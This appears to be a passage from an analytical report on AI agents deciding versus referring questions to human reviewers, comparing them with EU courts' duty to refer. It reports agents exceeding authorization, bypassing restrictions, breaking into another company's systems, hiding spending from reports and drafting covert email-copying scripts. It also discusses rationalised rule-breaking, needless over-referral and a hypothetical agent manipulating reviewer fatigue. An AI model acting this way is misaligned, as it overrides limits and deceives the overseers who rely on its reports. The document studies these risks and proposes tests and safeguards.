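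These results show miscalibration rather than strategic avoidance, because the models had nothing to gain by keeping a decision. The baseline prompt also stated no penalties, so a model with a threshold of 53% may have treated errors as minor. The experiments differ from the taxi claim in several ways. Several of the models are small, and all are now well behind the best available. Each task was a prediction with two possible answers. No model had to interpret a rule, and there was no policy owner whose ruling it might have had reason to avoid.

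### Changing only the expected answer

Researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier for courts by giving an agent two versions of the taxi claim. The policy, receipt, bus timetable and agent's instructions would be identical, but the background notes would differ. In one version they would indicate a 70% chance that the policy owner would approve the taxi, and in the other a 70% chance that the owner would refuse it. The researchers would compare how often the agent referred the question in each version.

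The two percentages must match because the policy owner's answer determines which decision is right. An honest agent is then equally unsure in both versions. If its threshold is 0.75, and wrongly paying a claim is as bad as wrongly refusing one, it refers in both versions. An overconfident agent may refer in neither, but it will approve the claim when it expects the policy owner to say yes and refuse it when it expects a no.

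An agent that gains from approvals would show a different pattern of referrals. Suppose an approval is worth 1 to it, and approving without asking reduces that value by 0.5 on average because an auditor may object later. Asking then has an expected value of 0.7 in the first version and 0.3 in the second, while approving without asking is worth 0.5 in both. The agent therefore asks in the first version, where it expects a yes. In the second it expects a no, so it calls the rule clear and approves without asking.

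If the background notes included the policy owner's refusal of an identical taxi, the question would already be settled (acte éclairé) and the agent would have no need to ask. Notes about strict or generous rulings on hotels and flights would be safer, and people unaware of the test's purpose could check that both versions seemed equally difficult. The wait for an answer would also have to be the same in both versions, because otherwise the agent might avoid asking only because of the delay.

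At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, researchers would need about 390 runs of each version to detect a fall in the referral rate from 60% to 50%. They should spread these runs over many different claims, because repeated runs of one claim would mostly show how the agent handles that claim.

Training that rewarded approvals could cause a difference between the versions even if the agent had no plan, but the company would still have an agent that withheld the questions most likely to go against it. Finding no difference would not prove that the agent behaves well at work, because it might have recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

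### The nearest experiments

Researchers already use paired designs of this kind for other purposes. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), the agent always has to check a server's free disk space. The researchers vary only whether the agent sees a notice denying it access and whether its instructions claim that the owner has given permission.

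*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) examines eight models' written reasoning about whether to escalate a risk, with and without an instruction to pursue profit. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of runs in both conditions, but the instruction changed how they used financial arguments. The share of reasoning traces that cited profitability as a reason to escalate, for instance because a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation, fell from 56.0% without the instruction to 46.1% with it. The share of runs in which a model acknowledged the risk, dismissed it on financial grounds and did not escalate it rose from 6.4% to 11.9%.

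That resembles the last step in the taxi case, where the agent sees the doubt and acts anyway. However, the researchers varied the goal, not the answer an authority would give. Most runs also did not show the pattern, and a model's written reasons may not have produced its choice.

The nearest parallel to calling a rule clear comes from Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a set of rules, including one to avoid helping with serious harm. They then trained it further, rewarding it for breaking this rule when harmful requests came in a particular format. For comparison, they gave the original model only the second round of training.

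Both models gave harmful answers at about the same rate, but they reasoned differently. The model with the rule training argued before 92% of its harmful answers that its rules did not cover the request, in one case because the object was "just a small weapon". The comparison model did this before 34% of its harmful answers, and its reasoning often contained no justification. Reminding the models of their rules did not restore the refusals, so forgetting the rules probably doesn't explain the harmful answers.

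A company could create a milder version of this conflict by training an agent on its travel policy and then scoring it on approved claims. But Khursheed and colleagues rewarded rule-breaking directly, which a company is unlikely to do on purpose. Their model also had nobody to ask, so the experiment shows how an agent can come to justify breaking a rule, but not whether it does so to avoid a referral.

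In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, for example by deleting emails when it was asked only to suggest which to delete. Agents could contact a simulated user, who accepted proposals within the task and refused those outside it. Nothing in the software blocked the forbidden action.

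Four recent models, each tested with three sets of agent software and at two levels of reasoning effort, produced 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. They consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, as agents exceeded their authorization in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, reasoning helped most when the prompt also stated the costs, which may partly explain why the results differ.

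Agents that consulted the user exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the subject area. Asking may have kept the agents within bounds, or more cautious agents may ask more and also overstep less. The user's policy was the same throughout, so the study cannot show whether agents asked less when they expected a refusal. The 14.0% figure also does not measure how often agents defied the user, because an agent may have asked about something other than the action that exceeded its authorization.

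Agents seem to rarely defy a denial in simple tests. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out none of 300 actions after an explicit denial, and completed 293 of 300 approved ones. With only 300 attempts, the true rate of defiance could still be as high as about 1%. Agents apparently follow a clear "no" to a specific request much more reliably than a general limit they have to apply themselves, so whether they decide to ask deserves more attention than whether they obey the answer.

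Small changes in the instructions can also alter how often agents ask for approval, with no strategy involved. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in its system prompt with one saying that actions needed approval only when the rules or the user required it. Across two small models, needless requests fell from 278 to 112 in 1,920 episodes, while needed requests fell only from 1,030 to 1,015.

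*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personal assistants, gave two models instructions either not to bother the user or to ask when unsure. These instructions changed the number of questions by at most 0.3 per episode. The two results are compatible because the reworded sentence told agents which actions needed approval, while these instructions indicated only how welcome a question would be. An expected-answer test would have to keep such sentences identical, since a change in one could account for the whole difference in results.

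### Agents that exceeded their authorization

Developers have published several accounts of agents that continued when they should have stopped or asked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company had been using internally, built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around it.

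In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's rules and bypassed a restriction so that it could publish. A conflict between instructions is an obvious question to refer, but the model settled it alone. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole work sessions and later restored limited use. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. This part of the problem is a failure to notice the question, because an agent cannot ask about a limit it has forgotten.

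Forgetting cannot explain every incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Khursheed and colleagues, citing the evaluation organisation METR, note that the agents had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI described the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI called them "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

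The UK's AI Security Institute found similar reasoning when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes recognised that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The expenses agent could use either excuse. The institute cautioned that the environment was simulated with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, and that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected its behaviour.

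In late September, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could pursue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was hard to find the balance between overstepping and stopping early.

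An incident reported in October resembles the expenses case more closely. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without authorization and left the spending out of its report. The omission is more worrying than the spending, because a company that relies on the agent's report would not know there had been anything to refer.

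On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent, after its working context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as suggesting that the behaviour might come from training against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The company said it was uncertain about this explanation.

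All these agents acted beyond their authorization, and some recognised the limit before they crossed it. Ignorance cannot explain those cases, but why the agents went ahead is still unclear. Training that rewards finished tasks would be enough to explain most of the behaviour, even if the agents had no preference for keeping decisions away from people. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's rules may be one factor. If answers came immediately and asking did not block the task, an agent that only wants to finish should ask readily, while one that wants to keep control should still avoid asking. None of the incidents tests this difference.

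The accounts are also poor evidence of how common the behaviour is. They cover failures serious enough for somebody to notice, and seldom mention how often agents stopped and asked in similar situations. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a disclosure framework that OpenAI introduced in September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes an earlier statement in which the company acknowledged that developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. More reports in the autumn may therefore reflect more disclosure as well as more incidents.

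Outside researchers are now looking at motive more directly. Under an agreement OpenAI announced in November, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, will examine whether the company's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not encourage subversion, demanding tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publish its findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. All four claims could be true of a model that still approves the late taxi without asking, because calling a doubtful expense rule clear hardly amounts to subversion.

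## AI agents that refer too much and the load on reviewers

The expenses agent could also fail by referring too many claims. It might ask the policy owner about the late taxi, a four-euro coffee and a train ticket that the policy plainly covers. The agent would make no mistakes, but the policy owner would spend the morning on claims that needed no decision.

An agent might refer too many decisions because it underestimates its accuracy, or because its training punished errors much more than needless questions. It might also do so strategically, for example to shift blame or wear its reviewers down. Researchers have found underconfidence in some models and have shown that training can change how a model asks. Strategic over-referral by AI agents is still conjecture, although there is good evidence that people pass on decisions to avoid blame.

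### Underconfidence and lopsided penalties

DiSorbo and Ju found that Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini underestimated their accuracy in most conditions. But underconfidence can't fully explain the escalation thresholds above 90%, because GPT-5-mini had the lowest threshold, and Llama escalated readily even when given a hint about its likely accuracy.

Training could give an agent a high threshold even if the agent isn't underconfident. Suppose a developer deducts 10 points for a wrong decision and 0.1 for a referral. By the earlier formula, the agent scores best if it refers whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 0.1/10 = 99%. If an error actually costs the company only four times as much as a referral, the best threshold is 75%, and the agent needlessly refers every case in which its chance of being right is between 75% and 99%.

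Models can learn to follow such numbers closely. With the hint, DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model did so even when an error was weighted 50 times as heavily as an escalation, which puts the best threshold at 98%. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting alone left models either asking about every query or asking vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. They trained a model with a reward whose sign depended on whether the query was ambiguous, so it learned both when and how to ask.

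These experiments show that a developer can change how readily an agent asks by changing its rewards. They don't show that models with high thresholds acquired them this way. To establish that, we would need to know what penalties their developers used.

### Passing the blame in experiments on people

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, five for each player, or unfairly, nine each for A and B and one each for the other two. In some versions, A could also leave the choice to B, who had the same options and financial interest. In some versions, one of the other two players could spend a point after the choice to take up to seven points from the others.

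Punishment fell mostly on whoever made the final choice. A lost 4.27 points on average after choosing the unfair division directly, but only 1.31 after delegating to a B who chose the same division, while B lost 3.96. The share of A players who delegated was 17% without punishment and 56% with it. When punishment was possible, delegating also had the highest expected payoff for A, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. Each figure comes from only about 35 A players, but the difference in delegation is unlikely to be due to chance. B had no extra skill or information, so the obvious explanation is that A players delegated to avoid punishment.

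In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die. A lost 2.98 points if the die chose the unfair division, so A could shift blame less easily to chance than to a person. When other students played the original game for ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The students seem to have learned from experience that delegating benefited them.

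Later experiments differ on how much the other person has to do for blame to shift. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) found that decision makers could shift blame even to someone who had only unfair options to choose from. But in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a spokesperson only announced the decision, and recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way the spokespersons delivered the news.

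In 2016, Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham studied more ordinary choices. In one experiment, described in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants imagined booking a hotel for themselves or their boss and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when booking for the boss, especially when the options were two-star rather than five-star hotels. Across seven experiments on meals, hotels, investments and tasks, people were two to three times as likely to delegate if the choice affected others and the options were unappealing, according to The Irish Times' *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs*.

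The researchers also told some participants that the boss would know who had chosen the hotel, and others that the boss would not. Participants delegated more when the boss would know, which suggests that they wanted to avoid blame. But even those who would stay anonymous delegated more for the boss than for themselves, so feeling responsible also mattered. In eight follow-up experiments, reported in *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams traced delegation to the regret people expected to feel if they chose wrongly.

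Steffel (2016) reports in *With great power, comes great responsibility* that participants with only unappealing options would delegate to a coworker who knew nothing about the matter, as long as that person could take the blame. They were less willing to delegate if they would still be officially responsible. This suggests that they delegated to avoid blame rather than to get a better answer, much as the Dutch judges in *Massar* referred a question they could already answer.

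### How training could replace the motive

An AI agent has no salary to lose, and nobody deducts points from it for a bad decision. It may not remember the decision the next day. We therefore can't assume that it refers decisions to others for the same reasons people do.

But an agent can act as if it feared blame without actually fearing it. If training penalises errors the agent makes alone but not errors a human approved, it will favour asking whenever the outcome might be bad, even if the human knows less than the agent. The agent can keep this habit after training ends and the penalties stop. It might also have learned the habit from human writing, which contains many examples of people trying to avoid blame, though this is speculation.

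Steffel's hotel experiment would be easy to adapt to AI agents. Researchers could give an agent the same doubtful expense claims twice, telling it once that it will be recorded as the decision maker and once that it will not. An agent that is only underconfident should ask for help equally often both times. Researchers could also let the agent choose whether to ask an expert with no authority or a manager who has authority but has never read the travel policy. Choosing the manager would suggest that the agent was trying to avoid blame, although it might also have learned to respect authority.

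### How well agents choose their questions

*LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing information, separately flags three kinds of needless questions: those an agent repeats, those the task already answers, and those that bring too little improvement for how many the agent asks.

Most studies have found that agents ask too little. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gave AI assistants an average score of 24.2% for asking clarifying questions, and 12 older models scored below 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%, so this behavior can change quickly between generations.

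*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both errors together. The researchers added several gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, to each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that targeted one of these gaps. The researchers measured recall, the share of gaps that an agent resolved by asking, and precision, the share of the agent's questions that targeted a gap.

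An agent could achieve high recall by asking about everything, so the main score combines recall with precision. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives a combined score of 14.5%.

| Model | Database recall | Database precision | Programming recall | Programming precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
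| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

An agent can ask many irrelevant questions and still fail to ask the ones it needs to. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked nearly three irrelevant questions for every relevant one and left about two thirds of the gaps unresolved. The true share of irrelevant questions may be smaller, because the simulated colleague treated any question outside its prepared list as irrelevant, including sensible ones. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward based on the combined score, and both its recall and its precision improved.

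*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other, by refusing or asking for clarification. An agent that always asks therefore fails every pair, as does one that always acts. The models were right in 80.6% of the cases where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Not all of its failures to act were needless questions, since an agent can also try to act and fail to complete the step.

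Agents also ask at the wrong time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but this label is doubtful because every task lacked some information, though agents could complete some tasks without it.

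Their evidence on timing is stronger. In another set of tasks, they supplied the missing information at fixed points. If an agent didn't know the goal, learning it after 10% of the work raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 0.40 to 0.78, but learning it after 70% brought no improvement. When GPT-5.2 asked in the office tasks, its first question came on average 43% of the way through. A reviewer may therefore spend time on a good question whose answer comes too late to help.

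### What extra questions do to the queue

Suppose one policy owner can answer 10 questions a day and takes them in the order they arrive. If arrivals and handling times vary randomly (following a Poisson process and an exponential distribution, respectively), the mean time from question to answer, including the time spent answering, is 1/(10 − a) days, where a is the average number of questions arriving per day.

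| Questions per day | Mean time to an answer | Mean number of open questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |

At 5 questions a day, an answer comes back in about an hour and a half of an eight-hour working day. Going from 9 to 9.5 questions a day doubles the delay, because a busy reviewer has hardly any quiet periods for catching up. At 10 or more, the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

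Most of this delay falls on other questions. The mean number of open questions is a/(10 − a), which is also the total waiting time that builds up per day. It increases at a rate of 10/(10 − a)², so at 9 questions a day each additional question adds about 10 days of waiting in total, of which only one is its own. An agent that considered only its own wait would badly underestimate the delay that asking causes.

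The earlier calculation treated the loss from a referral as fixed. If the queue doubles that loss from 1 to 2 while the loss from an error stays at 4, the best threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. An agent that keeps its old threshold will then refer too many cases, even though its judgement has not changed.

Trivial questions do less damage if the reviewer can deal with them quickly. Suppose 5 hard questions arrive each day and take the usual time, while 4.5 trivial ones take a tenth as long on average. The trivial questions then raise the mean time to answer a hard one only from 0.20 to 0.21 days. But the policy owner has to know which questions are trivial, and may start to treat every question as trivial.

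### When approval becomes routine

If agents send 40 questions a day to a policy owner who has time to read 10 properly, the owner can keep up only by spending a quarter of the usual time on each. The owner may approve the late taxi without noticing that a bus was running. That approval is recorded as the policy owner's answer, so the agent can treat the next such taxi as acte éclairé, even though nobody properly considered the question.

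The best measurements of this problem come from coding agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

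Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

These figures need some caution because Anthropic published them to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose. Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% approved the command early in a session.

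This may be partly because people don't understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

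Interviews suggest that fatigue plays a role. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), another study of developers, leaves for future work the hypothesis that developers review less closely as requests accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and shows that more escalation can worsen outcomes, but its results come from a model of human fatigue, not from observing reviewers.

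Most of this evidence concerns permission requests that the software makes automatically. An agent that decides for itself when to ask might send fewer and better questions, and reviewers might read them more carefully. Users rejected many plans, which is consistent with this, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

### From too many questions to wider discretion

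People who tire of answering an agent's questions often let it decide more. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

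Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated check reviews actions and blocks risky ones. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had adopted it because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner, which found that current systems often make users choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review they cannot easily inspect.

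Wider discretion can be a sensible response if nearly all the questions were trivial, since the agent should have been deciding them anyway. Users may also have reasons other than fatigue. An Anthropic study of how people use its agents, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users increasingly let Claude Code run without manual approval. Anthropic thought this might reflect growing trust, or users changing the default settings to suit a preference for greater independence.

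Those users still supervised the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that they interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. According to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the study also found that Claude Code stopped for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Users who drop the approval requests depend more on the agent's judgement about when to stop.

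An agent that wanted more autonomy could ask so many trivial questions that its reviewers loosened the rules. It could also withhold its hard questions, and a manager who counted only referrals would think it unusually careful. No study has shown an agent doing this. The permission requests in Claude Code came from its default settings, so they are not evidence that the model planned anything.

Researchers could test whether an agent is trying to wear the reviewer down by varying whether the reviewer can change the agent's permissions. An underconfident agent should ask equally often in both cases, but a strategic one should ask more trivial questions when the reviewer can change them.

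A company can lose control of the hard cases even if its agent does not intend this. Suppose the expenses agent refers 40 claims a day to the policy owner, nearly all for less than 60 euros, and the policy owner tells it to approve anything below 60 euros without asking. The agent can now approve the 48-euro taxi without deciding whether public transport was "reasonably available", and the policy owner will not see the claim.

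## Safeguards against both kinds of misuse

Many safeguards against one kind of misuse tend to encourage the other, as did the rule that let the agent approve every claim under 60 euros. European courts have long used some of these safeguards, and their experience helps predict how similar rules would work for an AI agent.

### Explaining a refusal to refer

A court will find it harder to disguise a preference not to refer a question as an exception if it has to explain its decision. The Court of Justice introduced this safeguard in *Consorzio* in 2021, almost four decades after *CILFIT*, by requiring courts of last instance that do not refer to show in their judgments which of the three exceptions applies. In *Kubera* (October 2024), a Slovenian case, the Court applied this duty to supreme courts that refuse leave to appeal when the application asks for a reference. The Commission had objected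 to such unexplained refusals in Sweden 20 years earlier.

The Dutch Council of State then asked how short the explanation could be. In immigration cases, Dutch law lets it dismiss an appeal with a standard formula, and it did so in 85% of its 11,047 judgments on the merits from 2020 to 2023. In one case, a Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children appealed after the authorities refused him a residence permit because he already had one in Spain. The Council of State thought existing case law settled the point of EU law and wanted to use the formula.

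In *Remling*, decided on 24 March 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that the formula was not enough. The duty applies whenever a party relies on EU law, even if nobody has asked for a reference. It also applies when no party mentions EU law but the court has the power or obligation to raise it. How much the court has to write depends on the exception:

| Why the court did not refer | What it has to write |
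|---|---|
| The question is irrelevant | Usually a brief explanation |
| The Court of Justice has answered a materially identical question | A citation may be enough |
| Case law settles the point, but the issues are not strictly identical | Possibly a fuller explanation |
| The answer is obvious (acte clair) | Usually a fuller explanation of why other courts would find it equally obvious, without detailed proof that they would |

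A court can also adopt the lower court's reasons, provided that the lower court explained why an exception applied.

The European Court of Human Rights had already developed a similar duty from the right to a fair hearing. That right protects people against arbitrary refusals to refer, but does not entitle them to a reference. In *Ullens de Schooten* (2011), the Court said that courts of last instance must explain a refusal in terms of the CILFIT exceptions, though it found no violation by Belgium. It found a violation in *Dhahbi v. Italy* (2014) because the Italian Court of Cassation had given no reasons, so nobody could tell whether that court had considered the question irrelevant or clear, or had ignored it.

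A recent example is *Gondert v. Germany* (2025), a case before the European Court of Human Rights. A retired partner in a law firm claimed at least 552,000 pounds in pension payments because younger partners received them for two more years. He drafted four questions about the directive on age discrimination and asked the German Federal Court of Justice to refer them. That court refused him leave to appeal and wrote only that it had "also examined the question" of a duty to refer. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and awarded him 3,000 euros, plus 2,000 for costs.

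*The obligation to give reasons for a refusal to make a preliminary* (2026), a summary by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, lists 24 cases on this subject. The court found a violation in seven and no violation in five, and declared the other 12 complaints inadmissible. Applicants must have asked the national court for a reference and given precise reasons. Even then, the European Court checks only whether the national court explained its refusal, not whether it interpreted EU law correctly.

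### The risk of boilerplate

Critics of the duty to state reasons predict that courts will learn to justify their refusals to refer more skilfully. Peter Hilpold, in Verfassungsblog's *When National Courts Say No* (2026), fears that *Gondert* could become "a blueprint for better-worded refusals", because the exceptions are easy to invoke and hardly anybody checks whether they apply. *The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* predicts much the same and criticises the Court of Justice for not defining how detailed the reasons must be. That criticism goes a little too far, since the Court did distinguish between the exceptions.

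Nilsson notes in *Why National Courts Must Explain Non-Referral* that in 2006 Sweden became the first member state to pass a law requiring courts to give reasons for not referring. In the Swedish judgments from 2013 to 2021 described earlier, courts of last instance usually named a recognised exception but explained little when they relied on acte clair. The law seems to have been more reliable at getting courts to name an exception than to explain why it applied. Without comparable figures from before 2006, we can't tell whether it also led to more references.

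The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes objected when a national court claims an exception to the duty to refer without explaining why it applies. In *Baltic Master* (2019), a Lithuanian court had called the answer clear without showing why, and the Strasbourg court found a violation because the company's request for a referral had been very specific. In *Gondert*, however, it said that a court refusing leave to appeal must at least indicate which exception it used, and a few words are enough for that.

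The duty may do more to correct careless judges than strategic ones. Nilsson argues that a judge who tries to write down why an answer is obvious may discover that it isn't and refer the question after all. A judge who already knows that the answer is disputed will learn nothing from this and can look for an easier exception. Irrelevance is attractive because *Remling* usually requires only a brief explanation for it. In the trainee's case, the court could dismiss the claim on a point about her contract and add in one sentence that the meaning of "worker" made no difference. If courts do this strategically, they should rely on irrelevance more often after *Remling* and on acte clair less often, particularly in cases where Luxembourg would probably disagree with them. Researchers could check this by applying Nilsson's classification to judgments from before and after March 2026.

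Supreme courts also worry about the extra work. *Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral under Article 267(3)*, a comment on *Kubera*, warns that a rigorous duty threatens effective decision-making in the highest courts. The Dutch figures suggest that the burden is manageable. Spending half an hour more on each of the roughly 9,400 formula judgments would have added about 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time lawyer works. The duty is also unlikely to make courts refer needlessly, because drafting a reference takes much longer than explaining a refusal.

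Both effects differ for an AI agent. An agent can write a fluent justification for almost any decision in seconds, so having to write one will hardly restrain it. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained to break a rule readily argued that the rule didn't apply. Asking the policy owner is also easy for an agent, so it might escalate a claim just to avoid a demanding form.

A company could reduce both problems by requiring the agent to give a short explanation, made up of checkable facts, whether it decides a case itself or refers it. For the late taxi, the agent would have to quote the policy, cite any earlier ruling and enter the fastest public transport connection, which software could compare with the timetable. That comparison would reveal if the agent had left out the 70-minute bus journey. A reviewer couldn't check an explanation that only said "the policy clearly covers this".

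### Liability, infringement cases and constitutional complaints

Reasons are more useful if somebody can act on them. In *Köbler* (2003), a professor in Austria was refused a long-service bonus because his years at universities in other member states did not count. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court referred a question to the Court of Justice, withdrew it and then decided against him. The Court of Justice held that a member state can owe damages when a court of last instance manifestly breaches EU law, and that failure to refer is one factor in deciding whether a breach is manifest. It found that the Austrian court had misread its case law and should have maintained the reference, but it did not consider the breach manifest, so the professor received no damages.

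Hilpold describes claims for damages against the state over a court's failure to refer as more theoretical than practical. They are also a weak deterrent, because the state pays the damages rather than the judges who decided not to refer.

The Commission can instead bring an infringement case against the member state. The 2018 French case mentioned earlier, about a tax on dividends, was the first in which the Court of Justice found a breach of the duty to refer. The Conseil d'État had departed from an earlier ruling about British tax rules, and the Court held that the Conseil could not have been certain that the Court's own judges would find its reasoning equally obvious. By January 2026, Hilpold could find only one other such case, about a judgment of the UK Supreme Court.

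Two cases are too few to worry most courts. The Commission also has trouble finding others because, as Nilsson points out, a missing reference is very hard to notice if no party raised the matter. More frequent cases could lead courts to refer too often. A court that expects the Commission to treat every later disagreement with the Court of Justice as a breach will refer questions it could have answered itself.

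Germany gives the parties their own remedy. As in *Kloppenburg*, a litigant can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court that a refusal to refer infringed the right to a lawful judge. The Constitutional Court intervenes only if the other court's handling of its duty was "manifestly untenable". According to Spieker, this can happen in three situations:

- The court doubted its own reading of EU law but did not refer.
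- It deliberately departed from the case law of the Court of Justice without referring.
- The case law was incomplete, and the court did not apply the CILFIT exceptions in a reasonable way.

Spieker searched the Constitutional Court's website and found 118 decisions on such complaints from 2010 to 2023. The court found a violation in 29 of them, or about 25%. He considers this figure misleading because the court refuses to admit 97 to 98% of all constitutional complaints, usually in unpublished orders without reasons. He assumes that the 118 decisions cover only the 2 to 3% of complaints that were admitted. At 2.5%, there would have been 118/0.025 = 4,720 complaints in total, and the 29 successful ones would be about 0.6% of them.

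The estimated success rate depends on the share of complaints that pass the filter. It is 0.74% if 3% pass and 0.49% if 2% do. A bigger problem is that the website may include some refusals that came with reasons. By Spieker's figures, 1.66% of all constitutional complaints succeeded in 2023. If only 2 to 3% pass the filter, most of those must succeed, but only a quarter of the 118 did. Many of the 118 were therefore probably refusals, which would make the total number of complaints smaller than Spieker calculates. If complaints about references succeeded at the average rate of 1.66%, there would have been about 1,750 of them.

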